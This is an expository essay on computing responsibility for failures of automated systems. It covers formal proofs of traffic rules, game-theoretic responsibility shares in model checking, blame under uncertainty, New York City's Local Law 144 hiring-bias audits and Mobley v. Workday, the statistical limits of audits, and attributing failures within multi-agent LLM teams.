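In 2022, Hasuo expected a complete set of RSS rules to take enormous effort, because even a simple scenario needs its own proof and the number of scenarios is huge. The effort required is falling fast. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs that settled famous open problems in mathematics, and most proofs about traffic rules are much easier. Carmakers could soon have proofs for roundabouts, sideways drift and icy bends that no human team would have had time to write.

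Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, because a separate and much simpler program checks it. An injured cyclist's expert can run that program as easily as the manufacturer can. Making proofs faster to produce may also raise the standard of care. A company could once say that verifying its braking logic would have taken specialists several years, but if the work takes an afternoon, failing to do it starts to look like negligence.

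But the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In the crash at 30 m, the manufacturer could present a proof that 22 m is a safe gap, and the victim's lawyer could present a proof that the gap must be 40.4 m. The checker would accept both, because each is correct for its own value of b_min. The two sides would then argue about how hard the car could brake, what the maker knew about worn tyres, and whether a driver should expect the car in front to hit a truck. Proofs cannot settle these questions, though test data and witnesses might.

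Translating a rule into formal language can also introduce errors. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the proof checker won't catch a mistake in the specification, and few lawyers or judges could find it by reading the formulas. For perception, there is often no rule to translate, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes a pattern of pixels a pedestrian.

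Hasuo meets the same limit in the simplest case in RSS, where one car follows another in a single lane. One result, that the following car will not collide, is a theorem. Hasuo admits that the other, that the car behaves responsibly, is not a theorem in the rigorous sense, because the five rules are not formally defined.

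## Responsibility computed on a formal model of the system

RSS assigns blame to whichever car broke a rule, so it works only where rules already exist. A more general method uses a model of the whole system and a record of one failure to calculate how much power each part had to prevent that failure. Christel Baier, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Dresden, has developed this method with co-authors in a series of papers since 2021.

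### What a model checker finds

A model checker is a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies a specification. The model consists of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and a run is a path through these states. The model checker searches the states the system can reach, and if a run violates the specification, it returns that run as a counterexample.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a glazier, Rebeca, who chooses between normal and rock-proof glass for a window. Ada and Julia then each decide whether to throw a rock at it. The specification is that the window never breaks. In the counterexample, Rebeca fits normal glass, Ada throws, and the window breaks.

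The counterexample proves that the system can violate its specification, and an engineer can replay the failure step by step. But it only lists events, without showing which ones mattered to the failure, and it leaves out Julia, who might have thrown if Ada had not. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) notes that model checking can show that a system violates its specification, but usually doesn't explain why.

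### Who could have prevented the failure

The method turns the counterexample into a game:

1. Choose the players, such as the components of the system.
2. Pick a coalition, meaning any group of players, and let its members choose again. Everyone else repeats what they did in the counterexample.
3. Check whether the coalition can now guarantee that the specification holds. Once its choices take the system off the recorded path, assume that everyone outside the coalition acts as harmfully as possible.
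4. Repeat this for every coalition, and calculate each player's Shapley value.

| Who may choose again | Can they guarantee an unbroken window? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| Ada | No, because Julia might throw |
| Julia | No, because Ada still throws |
| Ada and Julia | Yes |
| Rebeca, alone or with others | Yes, with rock-proof glass |

Rebeca could have saved the window on her own, while Ada and Julia could have done so only together. The Shapley values are 2/3 for Rebeca and 1/6 each for Ada and Julia, the same split as for the controller and the two sensors in the factory machine.

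Few people would accept this as a verdict. Ada broke the window, yet her share is the same as Julia's, who did nothing. Rebeca gets four times as much as Ada for fitting ordinary glass, because the calculation measures power to prevent the damage and she had the most. It does not take into account whether she had any duty to expect rocks.

Julia's share comes from the pessimistic assumption in step 3. Baier and colleagues also describe an optimistic version, in which everyone cooperates once the system leaves the recorded path. In that version, Ada could have saved the window by not throwing, because Julia would not have thrown either. Rebeca and Ada then get 1/2 each and Julia gets nothing. This division is closer to common sense, but the choice between the two versions depends on what Julia would have done, and we can't tell that from the record of this run.

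### The faulty centrifuge

The 2024 paper treats a program's modules, actions or variable values as players. It covers only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. But many failures are omissions, as when an ambulance never arrives. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to specifications that require something good to happen eventually, or to keep happening forever.

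The main obstacle is the number of players, because n players can form 2ⁿ coalitions. Thirty players can form about a billion, which is roughly the limit for checking coalitions one by one. The 2025 paper addresses this with refinement. The program starts with large blocks of players, tests which blocks can affect the outcome, and splits only those. It stops when every block that can affect the outcome contains a single player. Baier and colleagues ran both methods on a laptop with a 60-second time limit.

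| Model | States | Players with some responsibility | Every coalition | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals coordinating an attack | 60 | 20 of 38 | Over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Trains in a large station | 84 | 24 of 27 | 25.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Philosophers sharing forks | 36 | 22 of 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 2 of 53 | Over 60 s | 23.1 s |

Refinement helps most when few players matter, and costs a little time when all of them do.

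The most realistic case is the laboratory, which appears in a 2026 extended version of the paper. Ten centrifuges test clean and infected samples. After three minutes, a centrifuge should report an infection if the sample has soaked at least 4 cm of a test strip. The specification requires the laboratory to process every sample eventually and to report the right number of infections. A model checker found that the laboratory could report too many samples as clean. The responsibility calculation then assigned 1/2 each to Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler, which decides what acts next. The code for Centrifuge 5 contained "≤" where it needed "=", so it could stop the test before an infected sample had soaked far enough.

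This result is very useful to an engineer, who now has two places to look instead of hundreds of lines of code. It is less convincing as a division of blame. The scheduler gets half because it could have kept samples away from Centrifuge 5, but nobody had a reason to make it do so before they knew about the fault. The programmer who typed the wrong symbol gets no share, because the model doesn't include them as a player.

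The method can also initially assign responsibility to the wrong part of the system. In one of the 2024 tests, a communication protocol failed to deliver a message. Baier and colleagues first used the sender's stages as players, and the stage in which the sender waits for a reply received a responsibility value of 2/3, although the sender makes no choices there. When they included the transmission channel, the responsibility moved to the points where the channel could lose the message.

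### Two stones and one bottle

Baier's method determines what the players could have prevented, while Halpern and Pearl's definitions identify what actually caused the outcome. The two approaches give different results for a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing.

Chockler and Halpern model Suzy and Billy's throws at the bottle in two ways. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws are causes, each with degree of responsibility 1/2. If it also includes whose stone hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause, with degree 1. This is because the second model lets us hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit, in which case the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown.

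Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, find this problematic because it requires a world in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way, and his stone still misses. Nobody chose that miss, and they want to compare people's choices only with other choices. They therefore hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They give the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Physics determines whose bullet arrives first, but we would hold both responsible.

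The argument is persuasive about moral character, since luck is a poor reason to think better of Billy, but it is weaker about liability. Many courts would convict the second assassin only of attempted murder, because his bullet killed nobody. If two delivery drones ignore a no-fly zone and one smashes a window, the window's owner also needs to know which drone did it.

The same 2021 paper offers both a causal measure and a strategic one, though its causal measure is the but-for test applied to coalitions. A coalition is causally responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given how everyone else was going to act. It is strategically responsible if, at some point in the run, it could have *guaranteed* that the outcome was prevented, using only what it knew.

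Suppose three people are badly hurt in a car accident. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. With the others' actions held fixed, help from either the second or the fourth would have saved everyone, so each has a causal share of 1/2. The strategic measure assigns all responsibility to the fourth, who could see that one victim still needed help and that nobody else was coming. The second could hope that later arrivals would help. A log of who helped would support the causal shares, but the strategic measure also requires evidence of what each bystander could see.

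### Blame as an expected degree

The strategic measure requires certainty, and people who supervise machines rarely have it. Blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, allows for doubt. One lists the situations that a party thought possible before acting, and calculates

blame = sum over all situations of (probability the party gave it × degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the probabilities represent what an agent believes, not how often things really happen.

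In a hypothetical case, an operator supervises a driverless shuttle remotely and can press a stop button. If the automatic brake works, the shuttle stops without her, and her failure to press the button causes nothing. If the brake fails, she is the last safeguard, and her degree of responsibility for a collision is 1. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the brake will fail. She doesn't press the button, the brake fails, and the shuttle hits someone.

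| What she knew | Calculation | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 | 0.1 |
| A log of earlier brake failures | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |

She did the same thing in both cases, and her degree of responsibility is 1 in both because the brake did fail. Only her knowledge differs, and the model of the shuttle does not include it. Finding out whether she read the log requires access records, emails and witnesses.

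Chockler and Halpern add that courts may care more about what a person should have known. They mention a doctor whose patient dies because the doctor did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If reading the log was part of the operator's job, her blame is arguably 0.6 even if she never opened it. So someone has to decide what her duties were before the formula can be used to calculate her blame.

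Using actual beliefs instead would reduce the blame for complacency. A safety driver who trusts a car completely might put the chance that she is the last safeguard at only 0.001, and her blame would then be 0.001. The formula also ignores how bad the outcome is. A 1% chance of being the last safeguard produces the same blame whether the outcome is a scratched bumper or a death, although any sensible standard of care requires more attention when someone could die.

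### Chance and partial information

The stone-throwing example assumes that every throw hits, but real machines' actions often fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to systems in which actions succeed only with some probability. For example, two autonomous cars approach a junction in snow. If the first car brakes, it still fails to stop 20% of the time, and if the second brakes, it fails 60% of the time. The cars crash unless at least one stops, and neither brakes.

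For each group of cars, Mu and Najib fix the group's actual behaviour and let the other cars do their best to avoid a crash.

| Cars that drive on without braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| The first only | 0.6 |
| The second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is a risk neither car could have removed.

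The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. This is reasonable if the snow caused the difference, but not if the owners did. Suppose the first car had worn tyres, so that it also failed to stop 60% of the time. The same calculation gives each car 0.32, so neglecting the tyres would have halved the first car's share. A modeller can prevent this by including the choice of tyres as one of the owner's acts, but only if they anticipate the problem. Mu and Najib do not present their measure as an account of moral responsibility.

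Uncertainty causes a deeper problem for the but-for test. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. It points out that several causal models can match all the known probabilities and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case.

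For example, a robot brakes gently on ice and slides into a worker. Test records show that gentle and hard braking each fail half the time. Two models fit these records. In one, half of all icy patches are too slippery for any braking, so hard braking would have failed too. In the other, hard braking works exactly where gentle braking fails, so it would have saved the worker. More tests of the same kind will not show which model is right.

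An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on how "cause" is defined. Triantafyllou and colleagues added two conditions to existing definitions to better account for how one agent's choice depends on what others have done. In a simulated card game, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method used to assign them. Their own methods for assigning responsibility also prevent an agent from lowering its degree by making more of its actions contribute to the problem.

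### How much computing it takes

Computer scientists classify these problems by how the work grows with the size of the model. Problems solvable in polynomial time are usually manageable. For problems in NP, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Problems in #P require counting all the solutions. Problems in PSPACE need only moderate memory but may take a very long time.

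| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a given coalition is responsible in the 2021 games | Polynomial time |
| Decide whether one player has any responsibility, pessimistic version | NP-complete |
| Calculate that player's exact share, pessimistic version | #P-complete |
| Calculate it in the optimistic version, for "never" and "eventually" specifications | Polynomial time |
| Check statements about responsibility in Mu and Najib's probabilistic systems | In PSPACE |

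Baier and colleagues see this as an advantage of games over Halpern and Pearl's approach, in which checking for an actual cause belongs to a harder complexity class than NP.

These results matter more for debugging than for lawsuits, because a dispute between 12 parties involves only 4,096 coalitions. In the 2024 tests with seven players, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 500,000 states. In a lawsuit, building a model that both sides accept is harder than computing responsibility from it.

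### What the model leaves out

For the medical laboratory, the five questions have these answers:

| Question | What the model shows | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | The steps leading to the wrong count | Who wrote and approved the faulty line |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Yes, if Centrifuge 5 or the scheduler had made other choices | Whether the real machines behave like the model |
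| What could each party have known? | Nothing | Whether anyone had noticed odd results |
| What duty did each have? | What the laboratory as a whole must achieve | Whose job it was to test the code |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Anyone with the model can repeat the calculation | Whether the model leaves out anything important |

The gaps arise because the method can divide responsibility only among the players in the model. Halpern observes that smoking can never be identified as the cause of lung cancer using a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, Uber's decision to remove the second person could never be shown to matter using a model of only the Tempe car's sensors, software and driver. Baier and colleagues deliberately leave out norms and intent, so they avoid the word "blameworthiness".

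Learned components also fit poorly into a formal model. A modeller can represent a neural network as a player that can assign any label to any object. For the Tempe crash, the calculation will then show that the right label would have prevented the collision, which investigators could see without the calculation.

Halpern defends causal models by saying that they focus the argument on which model is better. That defence applies here too, because a formal model exposes its assumptions. If an expert witness only says that the supplier was mainly at fault, the other side cannot easily tell what the opinion rests on. When the expert submits a model instead, the other side can find a missing player, add it and run the calculation again. This defence works where both sides have access to the code and can afford an expert.

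However, Baier and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that the resulting fractions are very sensitive to modelling details. In their model of three generals coordinating an attack, the scheduler gets all the responsibility. When they changed one detail, so that each general first makes a decision and only afterwards sends it, the scheduler's share fell to 8% and the other modules got 92%. They suggest refining a model in which only the scheduler is responsible.

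An engineer can do this without harming anyone. In a lawsuit between the suppliers of the scheduler and the other modules, a court could ask the experts to run both models and rely only on findings that hold in both, such as that a particular party could not have prevented the harm.

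## An audit law in practice: New York City's Local Law 144

A job applicant rejected by software usually has only a rejection email to work with. New York City's Local Law 144 tries to protect such applicants by requiring employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The research organisation Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called it one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent audit of this kind.

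### What the auditor calculates

Local Law 144 places duties on employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion, not on the vendors who sell the tools. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. According to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, employers must give this notice at least 10 business days in advance, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

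The auditor first calculates a rate for each group. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the share of the group that the tool advances. For a tool that only gives scores, it is the share that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

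US employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the audit law and may keep using the tool, though it may still be breaking anti-discrimination laws. The audits cover sex and race, but not age or disability.

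### One rejected woman

Suppose one of the 70 women whom this tool rejected wants to know whether she lost the job because of it. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 50 would have advanced instead of 30. On the simplest assumption, the gap accounts for 20 of the 70 rejections, so there is a 29% chance that hers was one of them. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not. Even if the tool had rejected all 100 women, the chance would have been only 50%, because half of them would have been rejected at the men's rate too.

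The 29% figure also depends on the assumption that the men and women were equally qualified. If the women who applied had less of the experience the job required, the tool may have treated every one of them correctly. It could also have wrongly rejected more than 20 women and wrongly advanced others without changing the ratio.

To find out what happened to her, someone would have to rerun her application with the suspected factor changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with language model prompts. They would need her file and the version of the tool that processed it. Local Law 144 doesn't entitle her to either of these, or to an explanation, which CK had a right to in Austria.

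It is just as hard to tell from the ratio whether the vendor or the employer is at fault. Suppose a vendor's tool scores 500 women and 500 men, and the employer decides how many to interview.

| Cut-off | Women above it | Men above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median score | 240 | 260 | 0.92 |
| The top 50 scores | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

Because this is a scoring tool, the auditor reports 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 50, women fare far worse than the published figure suggests. The employer and the vendor can each correctly blame the other, since changing either the vendor's scores or the employer's cut-off would have narrowed the gap. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the audits for relying on measures that don't represent how employers use the tools.

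They also found that missing data could change the results. If a tool selects 42 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But suppose it also rejected 20 people who left the question about sex blank. If they were all women, the women's rate would be 42 of 120, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the tools could often violate the rule once one allows for such gaps.

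### Who complied, and who checked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Employers have a lot of latitude to decide whether their software counts as an automated employment decision tool, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

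Gerchick and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. That high share may have more to do with who publishes than with hiring software in general, since an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers or auditors overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. An applicant suing over a rejection from the previous year might find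 that the relevant audit was gone.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential instances of non-compliance, where the DCWP had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

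Enforcement may well become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would mainly produce more impact ratios, which would not explain why the woman was rejected.

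### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruitment platform, and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of their race, age and disabilities. An audit under Local Law 144 would have covered only the allegation about race.

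Mobley relies on disparate impact, a type of discrimination claim that does not require intent. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) explains that he wants to hold Workday liable as an "agent" of the employers who used its software. He does not claim that Workday was his employer. Holding Workday liable as an agent would help close a gap that Local Law 144 leaves, because a vendor that screens applicants for thousands of employers would then answer for its own part.

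The court allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide action, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar at this stage is low. More than 15,000 people have joined. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin ruled against Workday twice more in the summer of 2026. She kept the claims under California law and refused to allow an immediate appeal against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday may still win on that point later, since HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

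The applicants have used the court's power to compel evidence, with mixed results:

- They asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluations belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this in a discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025).
- Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to PYMNTS.
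- Workday did not have to hand over the data, code or results of its internal bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects them.
- Nor did it have to produce the applicant data it stores for customers, because its contracts give it no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers, when the applicants asked them, had said to ask Workday.
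- Workday did have to produce its own workforce reports to federal agencies. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so these reports are relevant to what it knew about demographic disparities.
- A list of the employers that had switched on the AI features went to an outside administrator, who would use it to check who was eligible to join the action, according to HR Dive.

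An impact ratio on a website provides almost none of this. The internal tests may have been the most informative evidence, but they stayed secret, and the reason could affect how other companies behave. Beeler found that Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice and that Workday had not submitted it to a regulator. Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June. The law firm Houston Harbaugh, in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, calls the decision a roadmap for defendants and advises companies to keep privileged tests separate from tests done for regulators. A company that follows this advice could publish a minimal audit and keep a thorough one privileged.

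The same newsletter warns that privilege is unlikely to cover routine testing done to comply with rules such as Local Law 144. This is a good argument for compulsory audits, because a legal duty to test produces evidence that a company will find harder to withhold. Requiring auditors to measure more would produce more of this evidence.

In November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer decides whether to switch on the features and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It adds that the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and could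 not analyse age because the data did not include it.

Workday also observes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is an informal but-for test. It shows that people are often rejected without the AI features, but not that the features make no difference. Testing whether they do would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants and similar jobs. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

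| Question | Audit under Local Law 144 | *Mobley v. Workday* so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | How often a tool advanced or highly scored each group | Whether Workday's AI scored most of the applicants is disputed |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Unknown for any one applicant | Disputed, and Workday says the applicants' expert gave no opinion |
| What could each party have known? | An employer could know its published ratios | Workforce reports may show what Workday knew; its internal tests stay secret |
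| What duty did each have? | The employer must audit, publish and notify, but need not reach any ratio | Not to discriminate, if Workday counts as the employers' agent |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Only partly, because data may be missing and old reports can vanish | The court can compel some records, but privilege and contracts block others |

### What an auditor is allowed to see

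Audits differ in what they examine. A process audit examines how an organisation builds and uses a system, through its test plans, approvals and complaints. TÜV SÜD's certificate for Mobileye came from an audit of this kind. An output audit compares the system's inputs with its outputs, using either past records or new test cases. An auditor with access to the system's internals can also read the code, the training data and the model's numerical settings.

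These kinds of access help answer different questions. A process audit is the best way to learn what a firm knew and who approved the tool. An auditor who can submit test cases can change the graduation year on a CV, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Past records can't provide this kind of but-for test. Access to the code would show whether the tool receives the graduation year.

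Audits under Local Law 144 are output audits. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave it largely to the auditor how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also lets auditors leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, if the summary discloses this. Two competent auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

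The auditor has to be independent, but that does not guarantee access to good data. Gerchick and colleagues report that audit firms have told researchers they struggled to get the data they needed. They also cite warnings that auditors might choose whichever data or model gives the most flattering result. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit firm Eticas, list data reliability among the problems they met. Eticas sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in audits, but no obvious interest in pointing out this law's limits. Even an honest auditor will calculate a misleading ratio from an incomplete file, and an auditor who depends on the client for repeat business may not ask what is missing.

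### Harms too rare to find

Even with full access, an auditor needs enough cases to tell a real disparity from chance. The impact ratio is 0.6 whether a tool selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men or 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. But if both groups had a 40% probability of being selected, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about half the time with 10 people in each group, and only about once in 200 times with 100 in each.

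Ruling out rare errors takes far more trials. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.0001. That requires n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the auditor needs about 47,000 trials in total. The trials must also resemble real use, and the auditor must start again after a substantial software update. A tool that passed could still wrongly reject almost 1,000 people if it processed ten million applications.

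Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a related limit for calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a tool says of 100 applicants that each has a 90% chance of being suitable, about 90 of them should be. Wang shows that an auditor who measures calibration on m cases with known correct answers cannot, in the worst case, get the typical error of the estimate below roughly

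(L·ε/m)^(1/3)

where ε is the system's error rate and L limits how sharply its miscalibration can change as its confidence changes. With L = 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, this gives:

| Error rate of the system | Uncertainty with 1,000 cases | Cases needed to get the uncertainty down to half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 percentage points | 800 |
| 1% | 2.2 percentage points | 80,000 |

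A system that makes a tenth as many errors needs 100 times as many cases to audit, so more accurate systems are harder to audit. If the more accurate system needs 80,000 cases, checking it equally well for a group that makes up 5% of applicants would take 20 times as many, or 1.6 million. When a system works in stages, the work of checking it can also multiply with each step. Wang estimates that a ten-step agent takes 1,024 times as much work to check as a single step if the work doubles at each step.

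The result depends heavily on the auditor's access. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the limit improves to roughly √(ε/m), and the number of cases needed falls from 80,000 to about 400. Reading the model's internals does not help unless it greatly narrows the forms the miscalibration could take. Without correct answers, no number of tests is enough, even with another AI system as the judge. This is a serious problem in hiring, because an employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

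Wang's theorem is about calibration, which Local Law 144 does not require auditors to measure. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio without knowing the correct answers, and with fewer cases than they would need to measure calibration. But the ratio is cruder, since it cannot distinguish a tool that wrongly rejects good candidates from one that reflects a real difference between applicants.

### Duties before harm

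Defenders of audits can accept all of this and reply that audits are meant to create duties and records before anyone is harmed, not to explain individual rejections. Data & Society describes Local Law 144 in similar terms, as a law that makes employers account for how their systems treat real job seekers, tell people about the systems, and let applicants request an alternative. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), written for employers, recommends testing regularly and documenting the results, so that companies find any bias before someone sues or investigates them. It adds that a plaintiff or an agency may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the relevant data.

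This is the best argument for auditing, and it fits the third and fourth questions well. An employer that has published a ratio of 0.6 can't later say it had no reason to look more closely. An investigation after an incident depends on whatever records people happened to keep. If an outside auditor had checked Uber's camera footage in 2017, the company would have found it much harder to overlook how often its safety drivers used their phones.

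Local Law 144 makes limited use of this advantage because it requires employers to measure bias but not to do anything about it. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, go further by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A published ratio matters more when a separate rule forbids the discrimination it may reveal. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, a standard format and the preservation of old reports, which would stop employers from erasing last year's audit when they post this year's.

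## Finding which agent in a team caused a failure

The employer and the vendor of a hiring tool can each blame the other for its results. Responsibility is also hard to assign within a single program that runs a team of AI agents, in which several language models, or several copies of one, work on the same task under different instructions. Magentic-One, for example, has an orchestrator that plans the work and four specialists that carry it out, including one that operates a web browser and one that reads files. CaptainAgent assembles a new team for each task. The agents take turns and pass on their results in ordinary language, so one agent's mistake carries over into the next agent's work. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an invented fact or a misrouted message can spread through many turns and make it hard to tell where the trouble began.

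Failure attribution means finding which agent caused a team to fail, and at which step. Researchers developed it for debugging, but it also seems to answer the first two of the five questions: who did what, and whether the outcome would have differed.

### The decisive error

The usual definition of a decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A mistaken step in a failed run is a decisive error if the team would have succeeded had that step been replaced with a correct action. The steps before it stay the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

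This definition applies the but-for test to each step and, if several errors pass, selects the earliest. That choice is only a convention, because the but-for test gives no reason to prefer the earliest error to the latest. The definition also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this repairs any later mistakes too, so an early error can look decisive even if another agent's later mistake would have made the task fail anyway.

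Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and recorded which agent caused each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until they agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

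GPT-4o then tried to identify the same agents and steps in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% correct, and going step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2% correct, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

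All three methods did better in aggregate, correctly identifying the browser agent as the most frequent cause of failure across the Magentic-One runs. That helps an engineer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show which agent caused a particular run to fail, just as an impact ratio doesn't show why a particular applicant was rejected.

Those scores are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on runs from the same benchmark.

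| | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o in 2025, best method | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| Best newer model in 2026 | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

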